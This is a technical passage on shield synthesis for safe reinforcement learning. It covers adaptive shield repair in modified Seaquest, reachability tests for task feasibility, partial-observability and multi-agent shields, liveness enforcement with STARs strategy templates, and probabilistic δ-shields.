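The second experiment does include that comparison. It uses Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine that rescues divers, shoots enemies and must surface for oxygen. Georgescu and colleagues modified the game so that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, eight times the original rate. In the evaluation, this rate doubles once the oxygen level reaches 48, which breaks an assumption.

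The agents learned from the screen image using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for up to ten million steps, with five seeds. A run complies if the submarine never runs out of oxygen.

| Shield | Training reward | Training compliance | Evaluation reward | Evaluation compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 19% | 0 | 0% |
| Naive: considers oxygen but not depth | 377 | 100% | 0.2 | 1% |
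| Static: considers oxygen and depth | 224 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Repaired in advance for the doubled rate | 262 | 100% | 76 | 100% |
| Adaptive | 225 | 100% | 59 | 100% |

The adaptive shield prevented every failure in the evaluation, but the agent's reward fell by about three quarters. Georgescu and colleagues give two likely reasons for the drop. The faster loss of oxygen leaves less time to score, and an agent trained in a deterministic game may have memorized a route that no longer works. They suggest that the agent may need retraining. The agent with the static shield scored nothing.

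The shield repaired in advance earned slightly more than the adaptive one, but with standard errors of 14 and 20 points, the difference could easily be due to chance. The adaptive shield's advantage is that nobody had to predict the change in the oxygen rate.

Full compliance here covers only the oxygen rule. The specification also requires the submarine to rescue divers at four depths again and again, and the repair removed two of these goals. The published record of the repair reads as follows:

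1. The monitor detects that the fast rate has begun as oxygen fell from 49 to 48, with the submarine at depth 35.
2. The learner removes the assumption that the fast rate cannot begin at this oxygen level.
3. The synthesizer reports that the specification is unrealizable.
4. The learner removes the goals of rescuing divers at depths 68 and 92, which makes the specification realizable.

The removed goals are consistent with the game's oxygen limit. The submarine moves 4 units of depth and uses two units of oxygen per step, so a round trip to depth 68 takes about 68 units of oxygen, but a full tank holds only 64. The goals at depths 24 and 44 remain because those round trips need only about 24 and 44 units.

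The main text of the paper describes a broader change to the assumption than this record does. In the main text, oxygen may fall by one or two units at any step. The recorded repair removes the ban on the fast rate at only one oxygen level, so if the rate later doubled at a different level, that would be a new violation.

The published rules also show how a repair can expose a conflict between other assumptions. One rule states that the fast rate never stops once it has begun, and another that it is always off at the step after the submarine is at the surface. These rules cannot conflict if the fast rate never begins, but after the repair they contradict each other as soon as a submarine with the fast rate surfaces. The system could then win by making the environment break a rule. The experiment may have used different rules, because the published list contains other mistakes and the removal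 of the goal at depth 68 is consistent with a fast rate that persists after surfacing. Either way, engineers should check that the remaining assumptions are consistent after each repair.

### Whether a repair can strand the agent

Georgescu and colleagues state that the current state always lies in the winning region of the repaired specification, so the agent never faces a deadlock after a repair. They derive this from a theorem about the repair, which has four parts:

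- The observed run satisfies the new assumptions.
- The new specification is realizable.
- Any run that satisfies the old assumptions satisfies the new ones.
- Any run that satisfies the old guarantees satisfies the new ones.

None of these parts guarantees that the current state is in the new winning region. Realizability means only that the initial state is in that region. When an assumption fails, the agent is already in the middle of a run, and the old shield relied on that assumption when it allowed the agent's earlier moves. The proof in the paper's appendix shows that a run the repaired shield allows cannot violate the new specification, but the old shield allowed the part of the run before the repair.

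The simplified Seaquest rules show how this can go wrong. Surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 takes 23 steps and, at the normal rate, uses 23 units of oxygen, so the old shield allows a submarine to be at depth 92 with 40 units left. The submarine can reach this state by diving straight down from the surface with a full tank and waiting briefly at the bottom.

If the rate doubles at that moment, surfacing needs 46 units. The remaining 40 units last 20 steps, and the submarine runs out of oxygen at depth 12. The repaired specification can still be realizable, because a submarine starting from the surface can avoid deep dives, but this does not help one that is already at the bottom.

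The experiment could not reveal this problem because the rate doubled with 48 units of oxygen left, just enough to surface even from depth 92. A submarine that left the surface with a full tank can be no deeper than 68 by then, so it needs at most 34 units to return. Under these rules, a submarine can be stranded only if the rate doubles once its oxygen has fallen to the low forties or below.

The recorded repair doesn't remove the danger for later games either. In a new game that starts at the normal rate, the repaired rules still exclude a doubling of the rate at 40 units of oxygen, so the shield would again allow the submarine to be at depth 92 with that much oxygen.

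The mine pump repair from the 2026 paper is a counterexample to the inference. It has all four properties in the theorem, but the observed run ends with high water, methane present and the pump off, and from this state the environment can force a deadlock at the next step. The repair in the RepairRL paper avoids deadlock only because giving methane priority leaves a legal pump setting in every state.

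Weakening an assumption can shrink the winning region, and weakening a guarantee can enlarge it. The combined effect may leave the current state outside the new region, so the argument must also assume that the new region contains the current state.

The premise is easy to test because the synthesizer computes the new region anyway. If the current state lies outside that region, no shield can ensure all the repaired guarantees from there. The repair loop must then weaken the guarantees further or switch to a fallback, such as surfacing immediately in case the rate drops again.

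### Repair time and what to do meanwhile

When the monitor detects a violation, RepairRL pauses the agent's normal operation until the new shield is ready. Georgescu and colleagues argue that GR(1) keeps the computation manageable, but they report no repair times. They acknowledge that the exchange between learner and synthesizer can become a bottleneck if the specification is large or needs frequent repairs. They say the adaptive shield switches to the repaired one in the Seaquest experiment, but they don't make clear whether the repair was computed during the game.

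The search in Georgescu and colleagues' 2026 paper is broader and slower. For the mine pump, which has only three variables, it examined 809 unrealizable and 3,762 realizable specifications before merging the best into one. They conclude that this method is too slow to use during operation and suggest predicting likely failures and computing the repairs beforehand, which again requires engineers to anticipate what might go wrong.

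Benjamin tried to shorten the search with reinforcement learning. A second agent, trained before deployment, chooses the settings for the logic-based learner, such as the number and length of the rules it may consider. The learner may miss every acceptable repair if the settings are too narrow, or take too long if they are too broad. Benjamin's method revises only assumptions, so it does not address how to choose between guarantees.

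A simulation can stop while a repair runs, but a real mine keeps filling with water. If the pump is running when methane appears, leaving it on during the repair breaks guarantee 2. In Seaquest, a submarine at depth 68 with 48 units of oxygen can wait at most seven steps at the doubled rate and still have enough oxygen to surface.

Designers therefore need to choose in advance what the system will do during the pause, such as switch the pump off or send the submarine upwards. This choice requires the same ranking of guarantees as the repair, since switching the pump off gives up drainage to prevent an explosion.

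### Adjusting parameters or learning a model

Other adaptive shields keep the rules fixed and update numbers in the model. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) revises the transition probabilities of an abstract model during operation. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves safety for a specification with adjustable parameters. According to Georgescu and colleagues, the first approach keeps the model's structure fixed and does not consider liveness properties. The second supports continuous dynamics and gives strong probabilistic guarantees, but engineers must bound the parameters in advance.

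In Seaquest, a shield of this kind could start by assuming that the submarine uses between one and two units of oxygen per step. It would plan for two units and initially forbid dives to depths 68 and 92. If measurements later ruled out the higher rate, it could allow deeper dives.

Narrowing the range leaves the environment fewer moves, so the winning region never shrinks and the agent's current state stays inside it. RepairRL works in the opposite direction. It starts with a precise assumption, allows every action that is safe under it, and forbids some of those actions when the assumption fails. By then, the agent may already be outside the new, smaller winning region.

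The cautious approach reduces reward from the start and protects only against changes within the chosen range. In the mine, adjusting the probability of methane would not help if the model's structure did not allow high water and methane to occur at the same step. RepairRL can handle that case because it changes the rule itself.

A shield can also learn the structure of its model. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn an automaton from the agent's experience. Georgescu and colleagues object that such a shield guarantees safety only once the learned model has converged, and that the method does not check realizability. Rare events add to the difficulty, because a model learned only in a mine where gas and flooding never coincide contains no evidence of what happens when they do. RepairRL can change the shield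 after observing them together once, provided that the first occurrence leaves the agent in a state from which it can still be safe.

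## Testing whether a shield leaves the task possible

The realizability check establishes that the agent can follow the rules forever, which it can often do by standing still. A shield may therefore exist even if the transitions it allows don't let the agent complete its task.

### Two reachability tests

Both tests start from the set of goal states and work backwards, using only actions that the shield allows. The cooperative test adds any state from which some permitted environment move, followed by an allowed action, leads to a state already in the set. When no more states can be added, the set contains the states from which the agent can reach the goal if the environment helps.

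The adversarial test starts with the set of goal states and adds a state only if the agent can answer every permitted environment move with an allowed action that leads into the set. The result is the least fixpoint μY. (goal ∨ Pre(Y)), with Pre limited to allowed actions. It contains the states from which the agent can reach the goal whatever permitted moves the environment makes.

| Reachable with help? | Forceable against opposition? | Meaning |
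|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A competent agent can finish the task whatever the environment does. |
| Yes | No | The task depends on environment behaviour that the assumptions do not guarantee. |
| No | No | No agent can finish the task under this shield. |
| No | Yes | The assumptions leave the environment without a permitted move somewhere, so the second answer is empty. |

If the test indicates that the task is impossible with the shield, the shield may not be the cause, so the engineer should repeat the test without it. If the result is the same, the problem is in the task, the assumptions or the abstraction.

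The cooperative test should also succeed in every state that the shielded agent can reach, not just the initial state. The earlier shield that let the agent isolate the mine pump passes the test at the start, but once the pump is isolated, nothing the environment does will make it run again.

### A corridor with a door

A robot moves along a row of four cells, and at each step it can stay or move one cell. It starts in cell 1, its goal is cell 4, and cell 3 is a doorway. The safety rule is G(cell 3 → X ¬closing), which means the door must never close on the step after the robot is in cell 3. The environment controls the door, which reopens immediately and so never blocks the robot.

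With no assumption about the door, the environment can close it at any step. The first round of the winning-region computation removes cell 3. The second removes nothing, because a robot in any other cell can stay there. Cells 1, 2 and 4 are safe, but the only way to cell 4 is through cell 3, so the shielded robot can never leave cells 1 and 2, and both tests fail. Without the shield, the cooperative test succeeds, because the robot can walk through while the door happens to stay open.

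Now suppose the door has a warning light, and the designers add the assumption G(¬light → X ¬closing), which means that if the light is off now, the door does not close at the next step. The shield then lets the robot enter cell 3 whenever the light is off, because if the light comes on at the next step, the robot sees it before moving and can go on to cell 4. The cooperative test therefore succeeds. The adversarial test still fails because the environment can keep the light on forever while the robot waits in cell 2.

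The last assumption is GF ¬light, which requires the light to be off infinitely often. It leaves the shield unchanged, because no finite run can violate it and the same states remain safe. But it does change the adversarial test, which now needs a layer for waiting, like the one for the robot in the wind:

μY. νX. [goal ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (light ∧ Pre(X))]

The robot can now guarantee that it reaches cell 4. It waits in cell 2, enters the doorway when the light is off, and leaves at the next step.

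### Deadlock and endless safe motion

The robot confined to cells 1 and 2 never deadlocks, because it always has an allowed action, but it can never reach cell 4. Checking that every reachable state has an allowed action rules out deadlock, but only a reachability test detects that the goal is out of reach. The non-blocking shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, for example, always leave the agent an allowed action but do not guarantee that it can reach the goal.

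A deadlock can also be hard to see in a log. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool in which a shield that finds no acceptable action allows the least risky ones instead. The run continues, so the log has to mark these steps for the deadlock to be visible.

If the environment is random, the cooperative test is nearly sufficient. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) used shields that keep the agent out of dead ends, states from which it can no longer reach the goal. They proved that a shielded agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if it is fair, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it tries every allowed action infinitely often.

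The theorem sets no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the goal. Suppose the light in the corridor is off at each step with probability 1/2. A robot that heads straight for the goal, waiting only when it must, takes four steps on average, while one that picks at random among its allowed moves takes about 26. In Evade, one of Carr and colleagues' test environments, a random agent reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and in only 8% with one. The shield does not push the agent towards the goal; the next section covers shields that do.

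### Worst-case environments

The corridor shield without assumptions is over-restrictive because it guards against a door that may close at any moment. Koenighofer and colleagues measured a milder case with a delivery drone that the wind had a 5% chance of blowing off course. With a shield that allowed no risk, the drone flew the long way round a building and earned a lower final reward than with shields that accepted a small risk. The delivery was still possible, so the cooperative test would not have detected the lower reward.

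Worst-case shields don't always hurt the task. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to cross a grid without being caught by a second figure, which followed a fixed patrol route although the shield allowed for any movement. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, whereas the unshielded agent kept getting caught and its reward stayed low. The task remained possible because the grid had a route that was safe even in the worst case. The corridor without a warning light has no such route.

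Uncertainty about the environment has a similar effect to a hostile environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shields computed from a model learned during training with those computed from the true model. The learned model gives a range for each probability, and the shield has to allow for the whole range. Agents whose shields used the true model could generally explore more freely. The ranges narrow as the agent collects data, but mostly in the places it visits, so the shield can keep treating rarely visited routes as dangerous.

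### Coarse abstractions

An abstraction can remove a safe route by merging it with an unsafe one. Suppose the corridor model keeps the warning light but treats cells 2 and 3 as one cell. The merged cell is unsafe when the light is on, because the robot might be in the doorway. Safety can't be guaranteed there when the light is off either, because the light may come on at the next step and no single move is certain to take the robot out. A move left might only take it from cell 3 to cell 2, and a move right from cell 2 to cell 3. The robot is now confined to cell 1, although the door and the rule haven't changed.

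The same thing happens when a tool divides a continuous space into a grid. Uppaal Coshy, by Brorholt and colleagues, initially counts a grid cell as safe only if all of it is safe, so one unsafe corner rules out the whole cell. Smaller cells exclude less of the safe space but soon become too numerous. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the coordinates so that the grid lines better fit the safety rule or the system's motion. A coarse grid was then enough, and the approach outperformed the standard method by several orders of magnitude in three case studies.

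In testing, Kim and colleagues' lidar robot often ran out of safe actions with a coarse grid but never did with a finer one.

### Partial observability

An agent with imperfect sensors may not know which state it is in. Carr and colleagues' shields track the belief support, the set of states that fit the observations and actions so far. After an action a and an observation z, the new support contains every state that is reachable by a from a state in the old support and in which z is possible. The shield allows an action only if every support that could result is still winning.

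This approach uses no probabilities, so designers need to know only which transitions and observations are possible. But the shield then treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. If the corridor robot's camera can ever mistake a lit warning light for an unlit one, however rarely, then observing "off" no longer rules out that the light is on. The shield again keeps the robot out of cell 3, restricting it to cells 1 and 2.

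Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, measured how much this costs. They counted a run as failed if it broke the safety rule and as stuck if the shield blocked every action. They compared the support-based shield with four others that use probabilities:

- The observation shield considers only the latest observation.
- The single-belief shield uses the whole history to estimate how likely each state is.
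- The envelope shield allows for errors in the estimated sensor reliability and permits an action only if it is probably safe under every estimate that fits the data.
- The forward-sampling shield is a cheaper version of the envelope shield that checks only a sample of those estimates.

The table shows results for two benchmarks, using the setting that gave the fewest failures for each adjustable shield. Obstacle is a grid with 50 states and only three possible observations. TaxiNet models an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway centreline.

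| Shield | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support-based | 1–2% | 98–99% | – | almost all |
| Observation | 1–2% | 98–99% | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| Single-belief | 16% | 52% | 35.5% | 15.5% |
| Envelope | 6% | 80% | 25.5% | 21.5% |
| Forward-sampling | 8% | 86% | 26.5% | 26.5% |

On TaxiNet, the support-based shield had an empty winning region. On CartPole, a balancing task in which each observation almost identifies the state, about 97–99% of runs finished safely with each shield that could be computed, run at its best setting, and no shield got stuck. The support-based approach had worked in 2023 on an earlier version of Obstacle, where even a shielded agent acting at random reached the goal in about 47 steps on average. Scarbro and Mangal changed that version's observations and added noise, so sensor quality probably explains much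 of the difference.

Their figures measure deadlock but not progress. A run counts as safe if it neither fails nor gets stuck before time runs out, so an agent that circles in a safe corner scores as well as one that makes progress. The shields that use probabilities can get stuck because they evaluate each action by the current estimate, without checking that the next estimate will leave at least one action allowed.

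Support-based shields are also hard to compute. A model with 50 states has more than 10¹⁵ possible supports, although many may be unreachable. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts and computes a shield for each. This method handled environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could, but it relies on cautious assumptions about what happens at the borders between parts.

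### Separate shields for several agents

When several agents share a space, a single shield for all of them quickly becomes too large to compute as agents are added. In the grid worlds of *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), synthesis failed for more than two agents. Giving each agent or area its own shield scales better, but each shield then has to account for anything the others might do.

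*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows the loss with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns most from (1, 0). A joint shield allows all three safe combinations. Separate shields that must ensure safety whatever the other agent chooses allow only (0, 0), because choosing 1 is safe only if the other agent chooses 0.

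In three of Adalat and colleagues' six benchmarks, no set of separate shields could enforce the safety rule. One of these, Pressure Plate, resembles the corridor. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through to the goal. The runner must always have a way back, but its shield cannot guarantee that the others will stay on their plates. The researchers therefore gave the ordinary shielded agents a substitute rule that bars the runner from every doorway and everything beyond, which keeps the runner safe but prevents it from ever reaching the goal.

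They solve this with a set of guarantees, which they check together before training. If the holders' shields keep both holders on their plates until the runner arrives, the runner's shield can let the runner through. In the three benchmarks where ordinary separate shields existed, such guarantees raised the team's reward towards the level reached with a joint shield.

Earlier results were mixed. In the 2021 grid worlds, separate shields led to policies about as good as those learned under a joint shield. In a harder task, agents with separate shields earned less reward than unshielded agents, although the unshielded agents collided more often. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) found that agents got stuck at the borders between shields because neither shield had information about the other side. Merging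 the shields of agents that came close together let the agents reach their goals in fewer steps, still without collisions.

### Override rate, permissiveness and reward

Most experiments report the override rate, which Georgescu and colleagues define as the fraction of steps at which the shield replaces the agent's action. A low rate can mean that the agent has learned to act safely or to idle. A corridor robot that never leaves cell 1 has an override rate of zero. If a light is off half the time, a robot that always tries to move right is overruled once on average in its four steps to the goal. Alshiekh and colleagues considered punishing the agent for rejected actions, but this makes idling even more attractive. With preemptive shielding, the rate is always zero because the agent can only pick allowed actions.

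A shield can score high on permissiveness and still make the task impossible. The simplest measure of permissiveness is the share of available actions that the shield allows in a state. In cells 1 and 2, the corridor robot has five possible moves in total, and the shield without assumptions allows four of them but blocks the only one that leads to the goal. Adalat and colleagues make the same point about teams, where a shield can allow many actions of little value while excluding the coordinated ones that yield the most reward.

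Knowing that a shield is as permissive as possible also doesn't show that the task is still possible. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that classical shields are maximally permissive, meaning they never block an agent that already satisfies the specification. The corridor shield is also maximally permissive. It blocks only what its specification and abstraction require, so the designers have to change one of those to allow the task.

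Task reward is closer to what designers care about, but it mixes the effects of the shield with those of learning. In Carr and colleagues' Avoid environment, an agent that appears to have had no shield learned to sit in a corner out of a moving robot's reach, earning an average reward of −100 when the best possible was +991. High reward can also mislead. In the mine pump experiment, the two agents with the highest evaluation rewards broke the rules in every episode.

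The reachability tests help separate these cases. If the cooperative test fails with the shield and succeeds without it, more training will not help. If the adversarial test succeeds but the agent still never reaches the goal, the designers should look first at its training or at differences between the abstraction and the real environment. Experimenters should also keep separate counts of runs in which the agent reached the goal, broke a rule, had no allowed action, or ran out of time.

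## Making a shield enforce progress

A shield can leave the task possible without making the agent carry it out. Georgescu and colleagues state that, as long as the assumptions hold, their GR(1) shields keep every recurring goal achievable from each state the agent visits, but do not enforce those goals.

Suppose the mine's designers drop guarantee 1, leave drainage to the agent and add the goal GF ¬highwater. Under the two original assumptions, the agent can always clear high water by pumping for two steps, so it never leaves the winning region, even if it keeps the pump off. The shield therefore never overrides it. No single step is a mistake, because even after a million steps of high water the agent could still start pumping and meet the goal, but if it never starts, the mine stays flooded.

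An ordinary shield can enforce the goal if the goal has a deadline. This works in the mine because the agent needs only a few steps to clear the water. It doesn't work in the corridor from the previous section, because the warning light may stay on for any finite time. The light can therefore stay on past any deadline, which makes the specification unrealizable.

### Why no shield can allow every good strategy

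For a safety property, a shield can allow every winning strategy by forbidding only the moves that leave the winning region. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) restates this as a theorem from earlier work. Mixing these strategies is also safe because all their moves stay inside the region.

Mixing strategies that each achieve a recurring goal can prevent the agent from achieving it. In the flooded mine, "wait n steps, then pump until the water clears" works for every n. A shield that allowed all of these strategies would have to allow waiting at every step, so it would also allow waiting forever. A shield that forces the agent to pump after 100 steps enforces progress but rules out waiting 101 steps, which works equally well. Any limit could be replaced by a more permissive one that also works, so no most permissive shield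 exists.

### Preserving the progress a controller already makes

In their 2017 paper, Könighofer and colleagues do not try to enforce liveness properties, because their shields interfere only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable, and with a liveness property that may never happen. They instead extend their synthesis method so that the shield's corrections preserve the liveness properties the controller already satisfies.

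Their example is an arbiter for two resources. In certain states, a safety rule requires it to answer a request by granting exactly one resource. The arbiter grants both each time, and the shield corrects this by granting only resource 2. The arbiter alone grants each resource infinitely often, but with the shield, nobody ever receives resource 1.

To prevent this, the extended method solves a Streett game, in which every winning condition has the form "if these states occur infinitely often, so do those". The game has two such conditions:

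- The shield's recovery phase must end infinitely often.
- If the controller's own outputs satisfy all the listed liveness properties, the corrected outputs must satisfy them too.

The game checks the second condition by tracking the properties on both the controller's outputs and the shield's. In the example, a shield could satisfy this condition by granting the two resources alternately. The extension applies to both k-stabilizing and admissible shields, but the published timings are for shields without the extension.

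The designers have to list the properties in advance, and the controller has to satisfy all of them. If the controller fails to satisfy one, the game no longer requires the shield to preserve the others, although the paper's definition of a liveness-preserving shield still requires it. If an agent never pumps, such a shield has no progress to preserve. Georgescu and colleagues also call their shields liveness-preserving, but they mean that the goals stay achievable.

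### Strategy templates

Forcing an idle agent to act requires a description of the progress it should make. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck provide one with strategy templates, which mark the system's possible actions in three ways:

- **Unsafe actions:** the agent must never take them.
- **Co-live actions:** the agent may take them only finitely often.
- **Live groups:** a live group is a set of actions, possibly from several states. If the agent is infinitely often in states that offer these actions, it must take one of them infinitely often.

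Suppose the corridor robot must be in cell 4 infinitely often, and the light is off at each step with probability 1/2. Entering or staying in the doorway while the light is on is unsafe. There are three live groups, each with one kind of move: going right from cell 1, entering the doorway from cell 2 while the light is off, and going on from the doorway to cell 4. The robot may wait as often as it likes, but not forever. If the designers also wanted the robot to eventually stop visiting cell 1, the moves that enter that cell or stay there would be co-live.

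The algorithm finds live groups by working backwards from the goal. It looks for states from which the system can move closer to the goal, puts those moves into a live group, adds the states to the target and repeats. Its worst-case running time is no longer than that of the standard method of solving the game.

A template covers infinitely many strategies, but not necessarily every winning one. Anand and colleagues mention an earlier kind of template that covers all winning strategies, but it takes more computation and loses many solutions when designers combine several goals.

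### How STARs applies a template

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, turn templates into shields for agents that have finished training. The name stands for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields. The agent's policy must give a probability for each action, and the shield adjusts these probabilities at every step:

1. It sets the probability of each unsafe action to 0.
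2. It subtracts γ × c from the probability of each co-live action, where c is the number of times the agent has already taken that action in this state.
3. It adds γ × c to the probability of each action in a live group, where c counts the agent's choices in the group's states since it last took an action from the group.
4. It replaces negative values with 0 and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
5. It sets every probability that is at most a small threshold θ to 0 and rescales again.

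The enforcement parameter γ controls how quickly the pressure builds up. Suppose the robot is in cell 2 with the light off, and its policy stays there with probability 0.8 and enters the doorway with probability 0.2. For simplicity, ignore the option of going back to cell 1. With θ = 0.1, the probability of entering rises each time the robot passes up a chance to enter:

| Chances passed up | Probability of entering, γ = 0.1 | Probability of entering, γ = 1 |
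|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 60% |
| 3 | 38% | 80% |
| 7 | 53% | 100% |
| 70 | 100% | – |

After c missed chances, the probability of staying is 0.8/(1 + γc). With γ = 1, it falls to 0.1 after seven missed chances. The threshold then rules out staying, so the robot has to enter. With γ = 0.1, the same drop takes 70 missed chances. c resets to zero once the robot enters.

The robot usually enters long before the shield forces it to. Without a shield, it passes up four chances to enter on average. With γ = 0.1 it passes up about 2.3, and with γ = 1 about 1.2. For any policy, the number passed up for a live group is at most (1/θ − 1)/γ or 1, whichever is larger. Here the limit is 90 for γ = 0.1 and 9 for γ = 1.

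If the policy chooses an unsafe action with certainty, step 1 leaves no action. Anand and colleagues solve this by first adding a small probability to every action. A high threshold can also leave no action. For example, if four actions each have probability 0.25 and θ is 0.3, step 5 removes all of them. Keeping θ below 1/n in a state with n actions prevents this.

### What the theorems guarantee

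Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy always follows its template, so an agent that starts in the winning region meets the objective. This holds in every run if the template treats chance as an opponent, and with probability 1 if it treats chance as random. The objective can be any ω-regular property, including any property expressible in linear temporal logic.

The proof assumes that γ stays fixed, although STARs are meant to let operators adjust it during a run. An operator who keeps lowering γ as the count rises can prevent the count from ever forcing the action.

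Two further theorems show that the shield's interference can be kept small. For runs of any given length, designers can choose γ and θ so small that the shield hardly reduces the probability of any run that could still meet the objective. If the template has only live groups, they can also make the average change to the policy's probabilities as small as they like. This second result does not cover unsafe or co-live actions, because the shield has to suppress those however strongly the policy prefers them.

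Results about reward need stronger conditions. If every state is in the winning region, suitable parameters keep the discounted reward (which gives less weight to later steps) as close as desired to that of the unshielded policy. For the average reward over an infinite run, the agent must also be able to reach any state from any other, because otherwise a visit to the goal could permanently cut it off from the places where it earns reward. Objectives more complex than a single recurring goal need a further condition on the states.

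Under these conditions, a policy that gives every action some fixed positive probability keeps returning to the goal even without STARs, much like the fair agents in the previous section. STARs help in practice by making these visits more frequent.

The conference version of *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem about this frequency for templates that treat randomness as an opponent. According to the theorem, there are parameters that yield at least one goal visit per N steps on average, where N is the number of states. This seems slightly too strong, because the shield does not push the agent towards the goal until the agent has passed up at least one opportunity.

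Consider an agent with two states, a base and a goal, that always returns from the goal to the base. At the base, its policy stays with probability 0.8 and goes to the goal with probability 0.2. Even if γ is so large that one missed chance forces the move, the agent visits the goal only once every 2.8 steps on average, although it could visit every two steps.

### The FactoryBot experiments

FactoryBot is a set of random square grids, 5 to 13 cells wide, with walls. Each grid has a region that gives reward and a goal region that the robot must visit repeatedly. The two regions were far apart in 189 grids and close together in 194. Anand and colleagues computed a policy that maximized average reward and ignored the goal. They then added the shield and recorded goal visits and reward over 100,000 steps from a random starting cell.

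With low enforcement, the robot stayed close to the maximum reward but seldom visited the goal. As γ rose towards 1, visits became more frequent and reward fell. Both trends were steeper when the regions were far apart, because each visit then required more steps away from the reward.

Anand and colleagues compared STARs with a simpler method that makes the policy more random, so that the robot reaches the goal by wandering. At similar levels of reward, STARs produced many more visits to the goal. With the simpler method, visits remained very rare however much reward the robot gave up. Anand and colleagues could not test the most similar earlier shield, by Avni and others, because its software was not available.

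The results are plots of averages. Each average covers only the grids where the robot came within a given distance of the maximum reward, so different points on a curve can describe different sets of grids. The plots support the general trade-off, but they don't show which γ to choose for a particular grid.

The conference version adds a simulated lunar lander test that shows the difference between allowing progress and enforcing it. The policy had learned to land safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. One shield only kept the lander from leaving the area or landing off the pad, while STARs also steered it towards the pad. Anand and colleagues ran each version from 200 random starts.

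| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

### Added goals and lost actions

Operators can add a goal during a run without retraining the agent. The software computes a template for the new goal and combines it with the current template. The guarantees still hold if the agent is in the combined winning region at that moment, meaning it can still meet all the goals together.

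Two templates can conflict, for instance if the only action in one goal's live group is unsafe for another goal. The software then has to recompute parts of them. This procedure can fail to find a solution that exists, but in their 2023 paper on templates, Anand and colleagues found the full winning region in all 1,400 of their benchmark games.

In FactoryBot, the robot could reach every added goal from every safe cell, so adding goals never shrank the winning region. To show that the robot responds to a new goal, Anand and colleagues provide recordings and a map of where it spent its time in one grid, but they do not report how quickly it responded or how much reward it lost.

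They treat lost actions only in theory. If an action is briefly unavailable, the shield leaves it out of the template until it returns. If the loss is permanent, the shield marks the action as unsafe and resolves any conflicts. Resolving them is easy if the live group contains another action the agent can still take. If the corridor robot can never enter the doorway again, the live group has no other action, and no template can get the robot to cell 4.

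### What the method needs

STARs needs a graph of the possible transitions, but not their probabilities, the rewards or the inner workings of the policy. For Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game, Anand and colleagues computed shields for graphs with 68,000 to 2.2 million states, which took up to about an hour.

The guarantees depend on how accurately the graph models the system. For the lunar lander, Anand and colleagues used a 60 × 60 grid of positions and assumed that each action moved the lander by one cell. This ignores the lander's speed and angle, so the 87% success rate is an experimental result that no theorem supports. Agents that use software tools often have no ready-made graph. The project's web page, MPI-SWS's *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems*, describes later work that translates written procedures for such agents into symbolic models.

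If the agent starts outside the winning region, the theorems guarantee nothing. The shield may not keep the agent safe there, because the construction marks an action as unsafe only if it leads out of the winning region. In the corridor without a warning light, for example, the winning region for the safety rule and the goal together contains only cell 4. In cells 1 and 2, the template marks nothing, so the shield lets the robot walk into the doorway, which an ordinary safety shield would forbid.

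Designers should therefore compute the winning region for the safety rules separately and use a safety shield wherever the goal cannot be reached. During training, they can also use a preemptive shield that keeps the agent inside the combined winning region.

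## Allowing limited risk when a shield blocks too much

The shields described so far, called classical shields, block every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. Under the stricter mine specification, a classical shield would keep the pump off forever even if methane arrived only once in a million steps. If every available action carries some risk, no classical shield exists. Better sensors or a finer abstraction can fix some over-restrictive shields, but if the environment itself is random, designers may have to accept a small probability of harm.

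Allowing limited risk requires a probabilistic model, usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The risk of a policy is the probability that an agent following it ever reaches a bad state. Designers set a limit on this risk.

### Comparing an action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed the δ-shield. For each action a in a state s, model checking computes val(s, a), the probability of harm if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. The lowest of these values in the state is optval(s). The shield allows a if

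δ · val(s, a) ≤ optval(s)

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 1/2, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) illustrates, a least risk of 10% means that the agent may take actions with a risk of up to 20%.

A fixed risk limit could block every action in a state where all of them are dangerous. The safest action always passes the relative test, so a δ-shield never causes a deadlock. Jansen and colleagues also suggest lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it afterwards.

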